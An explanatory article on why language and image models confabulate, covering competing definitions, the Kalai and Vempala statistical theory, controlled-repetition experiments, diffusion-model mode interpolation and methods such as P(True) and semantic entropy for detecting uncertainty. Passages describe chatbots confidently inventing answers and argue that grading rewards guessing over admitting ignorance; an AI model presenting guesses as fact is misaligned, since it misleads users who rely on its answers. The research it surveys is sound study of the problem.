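# Confabulation in generative models: why it persists, and how it differs from human understanding

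## What does it mean for a generative model to confabulate?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Language models, the generative models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make statements that are fluent, specific and false, with no sign of doubt. These statements are confabulations, although most people who work on the problem call them hallucinations.

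In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the four letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots declined to answer or asked for more context. ChatGPT did say first that the letters can mean different things in different settings, but it then presented its invented expansion as one of the most common.

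### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step then picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

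p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each w is a token and the bar means "given".

Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" the model gives "Polynomial" a probability of 3 per cent and "Perfect" 2 per cent, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. It must still select one. If it selects "Polynomial", mathematical words become more probable, and "Gaussian" is an unsurprising next word. An admission of ignorance is also a sequence of tokens, and it appears only if its first token is selected. Sampling works the same way whether the result is a well-known fact or a phrase that nobody has ever written. Users can adjust a setting called temperature to make less probable tokens more or less likely to be selected. A number called the random seed determines the random choices, so the same question can get a different answer under a different seed.

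The probabilities come from training. A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text isn't labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts pretraining, which provides only examples of fluent language, with ordinary machine-learning problems, where each example is marked as right or wrong.

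The open model Olmo 3 illustrates the scale of training. Its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides the base model's training into pretraining, a shorter "midtraining" and a stage that extends the length of text the model can take in. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the version with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion.

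Pretraining produces a program that continues documents, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In preference optimization, they use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The "Think" branch of Olmo 3 was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and then on about 105,000 prompts with "verifiable rewards", meaning that the score depends on a check of the answer. The choice and order of stages vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through these stages, including Apertus 1.5, whose developers placed reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and a variant of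 Olmo 3 whose developers skipped supervised fine-tuning.

"Think" is a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It generates these steps the same way it generates any other tokens. The steps often help, but the model bases later text on them, so it may elaborate on a false step.

Some image generators also treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, while many others start from random noise and refine the whole picture in steps. Users often want an image generator to invent things, which is why the 2024 guidance on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, treats false content as mainly a problem of text.

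### Confabulation and its neighbours

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. "Confidently" here describes the wording, not a state of mind. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. If a chatbot had written that it was unsure but that PGGB might mean "Perfect Guard Group Buy", the expansion would still be false, but the reader would have a reason to check it.

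Several other kinds of failure can look much like confabulation on the page. One is lying, which means asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A model with no better expansion of PGGB available is not obviously doing that. Another is repeating a falsehood that was common in the training text, such as a popular misconception. In that case the training worked as intended and the fault lies in the data, so cleaner data would fix it. Cleaner data would probably not have prevented "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which looks put together on the spot. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish both failures from confabulation because different mechanisms can produce the same symptom and grouping them together is unhelpful.

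A model can also depart from a document it was given. A summary of a report should be faithful to the report, which is different from being true. It may add a true fact that the report never mentions, or faithfully repeat a claim that the report gets wrong. Kim and colleagues recount that early researchers on text generation used "hallucination" for this kind of unfaithfulness, and that the word spread to factual error only with the rise of large language models. NIST still uses "confabulation" for both. Its example is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and an agency concerned with harm might not care which kind of error was responsible. The difference matters a good deal when explaining causes, because a model that summarizes a document unfaithfully had the right information in front of it.

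A model may also make a calculation error, such as stating flatly that 47 + 38 = 75 because it fails to carry the one from the units column. This belongs to the very broad class that Kalai and colleagues call generative errors, which covers any plausible output that is not valid. Their examples include "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" and invented birthdays, which have different causes. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, whereas letter-counting follows a simple rule that a model represents badly because it reads tokens instead of letters. The wrong sum resembles the miscount in that arithmetic also follows a rule.

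It is less clear whether the wrong sum is a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning, so a model that wrongly answers 75 every time would not be confabulating. But they also tested their method on arithmetic word problems, where a wrong answer that changes between attempts would count as a confabulation.

Even people who share a definition do not draw these lines in quite the same place. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, had three cognitive science students label 608 responses from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single student's judgement was 0.605, rising to 0.821 for the average of the three. (The study classed 59 per cent of the responses as confabulatory, but the prompts were there to provoke confabulation,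 so the figure is no guide to ordinary use.)

### The dispute over the name

Each current name for the problem implies a theory of what has gone wrong. "Hallucination" is the established term, but researchers use it loosely. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work did so.

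The objection to "hallucination" is that the word describes a problem with perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. The metaphor also suggests fixing errors by correcting the system's input, but in the case of the faulty summary the input was fine.

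Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories or explanations that a patient offers without intending to deceive. The term places the fault in reconstruction, where the model assembles an answer from learned patterns because a stored fact is missing. This is closer to what happened with PGGB. But the term has its own weakness. Filling a gap suggests a special process that starts only when the model lacks knowledge, whereas the same token-by-token procedure also produces true answers. Smith and colleagues also extend the comparison to the two hemispheres of the brain, which goes beyond the evidence. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* seems more accurate in finding the likeness in outward behaviour rather than in mechanism.

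In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to its truth. They attribute the bullshit to the system's purpose. Developers built it to produce convincing text, so its true statements are as much bullshit as its false ones. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that the concept does not apply to something that is not an agent. This objection has force against the strong form of the charge, in which the bullshitter hides what he is up to. It has less force against the weak form, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Anything without concerns trivially meets that requirement, but a language model also produces text that reads like assertion. A more practical problem is that a word covering both true and false outputs cannot pick out the errors. "Indifference" also does not fairly describe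 all of training. It fits pretraining well enough, but the rewards in the last stage of Olmo 3's training depend on whether answers pass a check.

The newest proposal is Scott Alexander's 2026 blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander compares the model to a pupil who does not know who negotiated a treaty and writes "John Smith", because a tiny chance of a mark is better than none. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this, but a model feels no embarrassment, and on Alexander's account its training rewards lucky guesses without punishing unlucky ones. On this view, confabulation results from an incentive, and the remedy is to change it. Alexander first planned to call the outputs lies, citing findings that features associated with deception are active in a model while it confabulates, but dropped the word because the model is not holding back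 a better answer.

Readers raised two good objections. One, writing at Astral Codex Ten, noted that brain activity can also differ between true and false recollections that a person endorses equally, so an internal difference of this kind need not mean the model knows its answer is false. Another pointed out that a model in pretraining spreads probability over all tokens instead of choosing one, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The idea of guessing without penalty fits a test that gives no marks for a blank much better than it fits pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues use the exam comparison to explain why the errors survive later training.

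### A narrower meaning

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with details that should make no difference, such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, gives an everyday version of the test, which is to ask again and see whether the answer changes. The narrower definition is useful in practice because a program can measure variation between answers, for instance with semantic entropy, even when nobody knows the right answer.

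By this standard the PGGB case is undecided, because the paper prints only one answer from each chatbot. OpenAI reports a clearer case, in which a widely used chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Kim and colleagues have since given "confabulation" a nearly opposite meaning, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and five sampling settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the people who reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. They reserve "confabulation" for questions on which every attempt produces a wrong answer and none expresses uncertainty. They acknowledge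 that the label depends on the attempts made, since another paraphrase could still retrieve the right answer, though in their experiments the labels stabilized after about ten.

The two definitions agree about the dissertation, provided that no rephrasing would have produced the real title. They disagree about sotorasib. Because the right answer sometimes appears, the error is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues but a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. A misconception that the model repeats under every phrasing is a confabulation only for Kim and colleagues. Both usages are current. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, still describes confabulated answers as inconsistent across repeated generations. Confabulation rates measured under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. The broad sense,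 a false or unsupported statement given without any sign of doubt, suits the question of why training produces such statements, since it leaves open whether the model would repeat the error if asked again.

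## Why does training on true text still produce false statements?

A model trained only on true sentences would not repeat other people's errors, but it would still make up some facts, for reasons that have more to do with statistics than with the design of any particular model. The theory behind this claim began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues then broadened it, first in a 2025 preprint from OpenAI and then in the *Nature* paper that opens with the PGGB question.

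### Predicting text and telling the truth

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text has to give them a fair amount of probability. When the same predictor generates text, it therefore produces similar sentences with its own combinations of people, places and days. Nearly all of them will be false, because only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations describe a lunch that someone actually ate.

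The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the publication date of *The Shining*. Nothing about the novel dictates that it appeared in 1977, so a model can learn the date only through repetition. But a model that has learned how numbers work can get an inequality such as 572 < 120523 right without having seen it in training. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong, so this part of the theory doesn't cover arithmetic.

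The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements: if a calibrated model gives each of a group of statements a certain probability, those statements turn up in real text with that probability on average. Now, some share of real text always consists of facts that happened not to be in the training sample. A calibrated model therefore has to give roughly that share of its probability to statements it never met in training. It has no way to tell which of those are true, and since false ones are far more numerous, almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. For nearly every training sample, this gives

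confabulation rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how much the data leave out, and a calibrated model will make up statements at about that rate. For example, if half of all posts about lunch appear only once, the model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. The approximation gets closer as the training data grow and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin.

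### Judging and generating

The later work covers errors of every kind and allows for prompts and answers of "I don't know". Models that never err are easy to build. One could answer "I don't know" to everything, and another could recite training documents at random. But neither is good at assigning probabilities to new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for, so any theorem that pretraining leads to errors has to take this ability into account.

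Kalai and colleagues compare generation with the easier task of deciding whether a text is valid, which they call "is-it-valid". They divide a finite set of plausible texts into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Each text to be classified is equally likely to be a valid text drawn from the source of the training data or an error picked uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can do this task without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Each error comes up with probability 1/|E| when the coin lands tails, so a text counts as valid when the model gives it a higher probability than picking among the errors at random would.

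Theorem 1 then says that for any model at all,

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and mis is the probability that the model misclassifies a text in the is-it-valid task. The ratio of valid texts to errors, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that one threshold, as the gap between how often the model's own output lands above it and how often real text does.

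For example, suppose that a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and that the plausible texts are the 365 statements giving each possible date. One is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information about the birthday gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so it classifies every date as an error. This is right when the coin lands tails and the date is an error, and wrong when it lands heads and the date is valid, so mis is 1/2. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

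The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only misclassified texts are errors that the model classifies as valid. Each appears in the task with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to mis.

Below the threshold, the wrong verdicts are on valid texts to which the model assigns too low a probability. Valid texts make up half of the task, so the probability that real text falls in this region is exactly twice the rate of these wrong verdicts. The probability that the model's output falls there differs from that by at most δ. There are at most |V| valid texts in the region, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of its output in this region consists of errors. Adding the error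 bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and there is reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose that 50 per cent of real text but only 40 per cent of the model's output lies above the threshold. The model could then improve its predictions by slightly scaling up all the probabilities above the threshold and scaling down the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss in that direction, so as long as δ is not zero, training can still easily reduce the loss. The published plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

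The theorem does not rule out the two models that never err, in both cases because of δ. The "I don't know" model's output is all above the threshold, but hardly any real text is above it, so δ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. For the reciting model, δ equals the probability that the next real text is new, which cancels the first term.

The theorem does not depend on the order in which a model produces its words, so the errors it predicts are not specific to token-by-token generation. One can write any probability distribution over texts as a series of next-word predictions, and people also speak one word at a time. Still, a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has no graceful way to admit ignorance, and according to OpenAI's preprint, particular architectures can add errors of their own.

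### Facts that appear only once

Turning the theorem into a prediction requires an estimate of how much a model has missed. Alan Turing devised a suitable one, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose that a collection of text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and that 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the collection. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that its fact is missing from the other 999 is 200 in 1,000. The next birthday statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the one removed, so the chance that it is new is also about 20 per cent. Kalai and colleagues call the fraction of statements whose fact appears only once the singleton rate.

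Their Theorem 3 applies it to an idealized world of arbitrary facts. Every question has one right answer, which chance picks from a set of candidates independently of all other questions, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. Then with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays |E| is 364. The proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement uses an attractive trick. Since training cannot depend on answers that the training text does not contain, one may as well imagine that chance picks those answers after training has ended. On such a question the model cannot do better than a coin toss in the is-it-valid task, so mis is 1/2, and doubling it gives back the whole of the missing share.

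If the singleton rate is 20 per cent, a base model should err on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The smaller terms lower this minimum somewhat. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 19.3 per cent with 10 billion training examples, 18 per cent with 100 million, and under 8 per cent with one million, so it is close to the singleton rate only for large collections of text. No one could prove a much higher minimum, because a perfectly calibrated model can err at just under the singleton rate. One such model memorizes every answer it has met, abstains on the other questions as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random.

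The 20 per cent is a share of statements, not of people, and it assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A few famous people account for many of those mentions, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate.

At the other extreme, almost all capitals of countries appear many times in any large collection of text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem doesn't predict errors about them. Models rarely get them wrong. The same goes for Einstein's birthday, whereas a birthday that appears only in one obituary counts as a singleton.

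Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not help much, and the theorem already allows for them. In the idealized world, the writers of the training text answer a given question with "I don't know" with some fixed probability, and a calibrated model learns to abstain about as often. The model learns how often the writers abstained, which may be unrelated to the gaps in its own training.

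The singleton rate does not fully explain why models invent references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so the details of a book or article usually appear in several places, including personal pages, catalogues and other people's references. By this measure models should rarely invent references, but invented references have been among the most notorious confabulations, and courts have fined lawyers for submitting cases that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala noticed the mismatch in their first paper and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many details reliably, even when the details are in the training text.

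### When the model fits the task badly

Theorem 1 places no restriction on why the verdicts in the is-it-valid task are wrong, so a badly suited model raises the error rate just as missing facts do. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Consider two sentences that end the same way:

- She lost it and was completely out of … her mind.
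- He lost it and was completely out of … his mind.

A trigram model fills the gap using only the words "out of", so it must give the same probabilities in both cases. If it picks "her mind" 70 per cent of the time, it errs on 30 per cent of the first sentences and 70 per cent of the second. Its average error rate is one half whatever the split. More training text would not help, because the model discards the one word that determines the correct answer.

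For questions with exactly one right answer, a version of the theorem gives err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt, where C is the smallest number of options on any question and opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can reach. With two options and an opt of 1/2, the minimum error rate is again 1/2. This version has no calibration term, so the minimum holds for trigram models however they are trained.

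In a modern example from OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 each time. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out one letter at a time and reached the right answer, 1. If the two models had similar training text, as the preprint assumes, then the text contained enough information to count letters, but V3 lacked a suitable way of using it.

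A better-suited model, or one that writes out its steps, can get the letters right after training on the same text, but changing the model would not supply the birthday of someone the text never mentions.

Kalai and colleagues discuss other causes more briefly. Some questions, such as requests to decrypt a message without the key, are too hard for any computer. Others are unlike anything common in the training text. A model may fail the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead if the riddle was rare in its training text, and a model trained on many copies of the riddle may do worse on an unusual variant.

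### A test with controlled repetition

Nobody can count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training text and then check every statement the model makes. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built their own training sets and chose how often each fact was repeated. *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026. Its two reviewers, Kalai and Vempala, were experts on the subject but not necessarily detached from it.

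Miao and Kearns started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records with six entries (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year). As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That slope is only half of what one would expect if the singleton rate alone set the error rate. This need not contradict the theory, since miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts it when calculating the lower bound on errors. But Miao and Kearns did not check each term of the bound, and the exact coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than its size.

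Next they fine-tuned four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, a birth date, a hometown, a college, a major, a job title and an employer. The share of facts that appeared only once in the training data ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent, and again the models made fewer false statements when that share was lower.

In their more surprising experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately disturbed a model's calibration. If calibration forces a model to spread probability over statements it cannot verify, then disturbing it in the right way should reduce confabulation. They trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, on data in which about 28 per cent of the facts appeared only once, then repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the rate of false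 statements fell by roughly 40 per cent. Their explanation is that the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts, so it less often samples from the statements among which true one-off facts and plausible falsehoods look alike.

There are good reasons not to apply this method generally. After the change, the model's ability to recall a fact when prompted stayed about level, when it would otherwise have kept improving slowly. A model may also repeat the facts that appeared most often in its training data, whatever the subject. The timing that worked for T5 made the GPT-2 models worse. Repetition helped them only at the start of training, and it reduced false statements by just 8 to 10 per cent. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide. Miao and Kearns leave open whether repetition would damage skills that depend on a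 rule, such as adding 17 and 38.

What the experiment does establish is that calibration and truthfulness can pull in opposite directions, as the theory says they should.

### What the theory assumes

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors. This assumption doesn't undermine their result, because they give a minimum rate of false statements, and errors in the text would likely raise the actual rate.

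Assuming that facts are independent is a more serious idealization, because real facts are often related. A person's name gives some clue to their age and country, and if someone eats the same lunch every day, one day's lunch predicts the next. A model that learns such patterns will guess better than the theorem allows. Kalai and Vempala's version tolerates some dependence, but the bound weakens as the dependence grows. Their version also assumes at most one fact per document, and they acknowledge that documents with many facts might lead to fewer errors. Theorem 3 also assumes only one way to write each answer. These assumptions are a reason not to treat the singleton rate as a measurement of any real model, although the basic difficulty with one-off details remains without them.

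The most important restriction is that the argument concerns a base model, before post-training. Later training can sacrifice calibration to reduce errors, and by Theorem 1 a model that never errs must be miscalibrated in this sense wherever it cannot tell valid texts from errors. OpenAI's preprint describes a trivial error-free model, which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. So the theorem does not show that confabulation is inevitable, a claim that rests on separate impossibility results. It also does not explain why confabulation persists after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading that rewards guessing.

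Even a model that is not calibrated can produce false statements. *Innovation* (2026) bounds the rate of false statements by how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. Suppose a million statements are missing from the training data, at most 1,000 statements in total are true, and the training data give no information about which ones. Then, with 90 per cent probability, at least 99 per cent of the new statements the model produces will be false. When facts are arbitrary in this way, almost every new statement is false, and a model that only recites its training data avoids error only because it produces nothing new.

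### Image generators that blend their data

Something similar happens with diffusion models, which generate pictures starting from random noise. During training, developers add noise to real pictures in many small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse the steps. At each step of making a new picture, the network estimates the "score", which is the direction in which the noisy picture should change to become more probable.

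Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on simple drawings with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no training drawing contained two of the same shape. About 5 per cent of the drawings the model produced contained two of the same shape.

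To find out why, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million more. Some of these fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, the true score switches abruptly at the midpoint from pointing down towards 1 to pointing up towards 2. The network learned a gradual change instead, so a number that started near the midpoint could get stuck there. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters. When they replaced the network's estimate with the true score, the in-between numbers disappeared. Using more training data or moving the clusters further apart made them rarer.

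Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still produced hands with missing or extra fingers. This counts against the idea that image generators get hands wrong only because the hands in their training pictures are small or half hidden. They suggest interpolation as the cause, but this is less certain because the true score for photographs of hands is unknown, so they couldn't repeat the decisive check from the number experiment.

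This failure resembles the trigram case in language models more than the birthday case. The data showed where the clusters were, but the network could not represent the sharp boundary between them. Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to sharpen the score between clusters. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests the cause directly, finding that a training penalty that made the learned score smoother also produced more samples outside the data.

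Making the score as sharp as possible is not an obvious cure, however. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, presents evidence that the same smoothing lets a diffusion model produce anything beyond its training pictures. Some of those new blends are useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers steered a model towards combinations of attributes that they wanted but the training data lacked. The network fills the gap between two clusters in much the same way whether the result is a useful new picture or a hand with seven fingers.

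## Does a model know when it does not know?

If a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training text, the model spreads its probability over hundreds of dates. For Einstein's birthday, it puts nearly all the probability on 14 March. Both answers are worded with equal confidence, but the computations behind them differ, so someone who could examine those computations might be able to tell a guess from a recalled fact. How well this works depends a good deal on which part of the computation they examine and how the model was trained after pretraining.

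### Why a sentence's probability is not a belief

The probability a model gave to its own answer, the product of its token probabilities, is an obvious measure to use, but it applies to one exact string of words, whereas a belief concerns what the words mean. Suppose a model, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 30 per cent of the time, "It's Canberra" 20 per cent, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 15 per cent and "Sydney" 32 per cent. The most probable string is "Sydney", which is false, even though the model gives the correct answer 65 per cent of the time.

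Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*, because different wordings compete for a fixed amount of probability. When the options for the most populous nation in North America are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because people seldom write "U.S. of A.". Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 85.2 to 89.2 per cent on a test about causes and effects, but lowered accuracy on some other tests.

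Length also distorts the probability. Each additional token multiplies it by a number below one, so a long true sentence will usually have a lower probability than a short false one. Researchers often compensate by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, though Farquhar and colleagues at OATML find little theoretical justification for doing so.

A model's probability for an answer is split among the different ways of wording it. Adding these up gives how often the model would give that answer, which is different from how likely the answer is to be true. Models learn from what people write, and people constantly repeat some falsehoods and leave many obvious truths unstated. The probabilities also depend on the kind of text. After "Once upon a time", a good predictor gives a fair amount of probability to talking wolves, but that isn't an estimate of whether real wolves talk.

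### Certainty, calibration and familiarity

Some of the disagreement over whether models "know what they know" comes from confusing ideas that have little to do with each other, such as certainty and confidence. Certainty, in the strict sense, means being entitled to rule out error. Someone who has worked through 47 + 38 and checked each column comes close to certainty, but even a well-founded confidence of 99 per cent does not, because it still allows for error.

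Calibration is a much weaker requirement, and it applies to groups of answers. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 99 per cent confidence, about ten will be wrong, with the same stated confidence as the correct ones. A model that gets 60 per cent of a set of questions right and gives every answer 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the errors.

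For that reason, researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance. The model that always states 60 per cent would get 0.5.

A model's internal activity may differ between names that were common in its training text and names that were not. This familiarity signal could be strong even when the model lacks the fact a user wants, much as people can feel sure they know a name they cannot recall.

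### Asking the model to grade itself

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because each answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's models of the time, which had up to 52 billion weights, on such questions. The largest were well calibrated, meaning that the probability they assigned to a letter matched how often that letter was right. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because the models chose it too rarely. Comparing listed options is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is true.

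For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50 per cent for typical answers. It became more useful with examples, and when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts. If the model names Thomas Jefferson as the third president of the United States in two of five attempts and James Monroe in only one, the list is evidence against Monroe. Models of every size were better at grading smaller models' answers than their own, perhaps because a gap in knowledge that produces a wrong answer also affects the model's judgement of that answer.

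Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an added output to estimate the share that would be correct. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on story completion. Training on those tasks as well raised the story-completion score to 0.853.

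A model trained to predict whether it will answer correctly might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions depended at least partly on what the particular model could do.

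A model's judgments about truth are also model outputs, and they can be poor. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) took 1,001 scientific answers from Reddit and used a language model to plant a false claim in each, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA". GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly judged whether an answer contained an error 67 per cent of the time. This fell to 60 per cent when it compared two answers side by side. The smallest models tested were close to chance. Because the models were not judging their own mistakes, the experiment tests fact-checking more than self-knowledge, but P(True) depends on the same ability.

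### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues get around both the wording problem and the unreliable verdict. Their method asks the same question several times, usually ten, and measures how far the answers disagree in meaning. A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then

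SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the answers in group c, the sum runs over all groups and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes the unit the nat. (A fuller version weights the answers by their probabilities, and performs about as well.)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If nine mean one thing and one means another, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats. Five meanings with two answers each give −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. The maximum for ten answers is 2.30 nats, when all ten differ in meaning.

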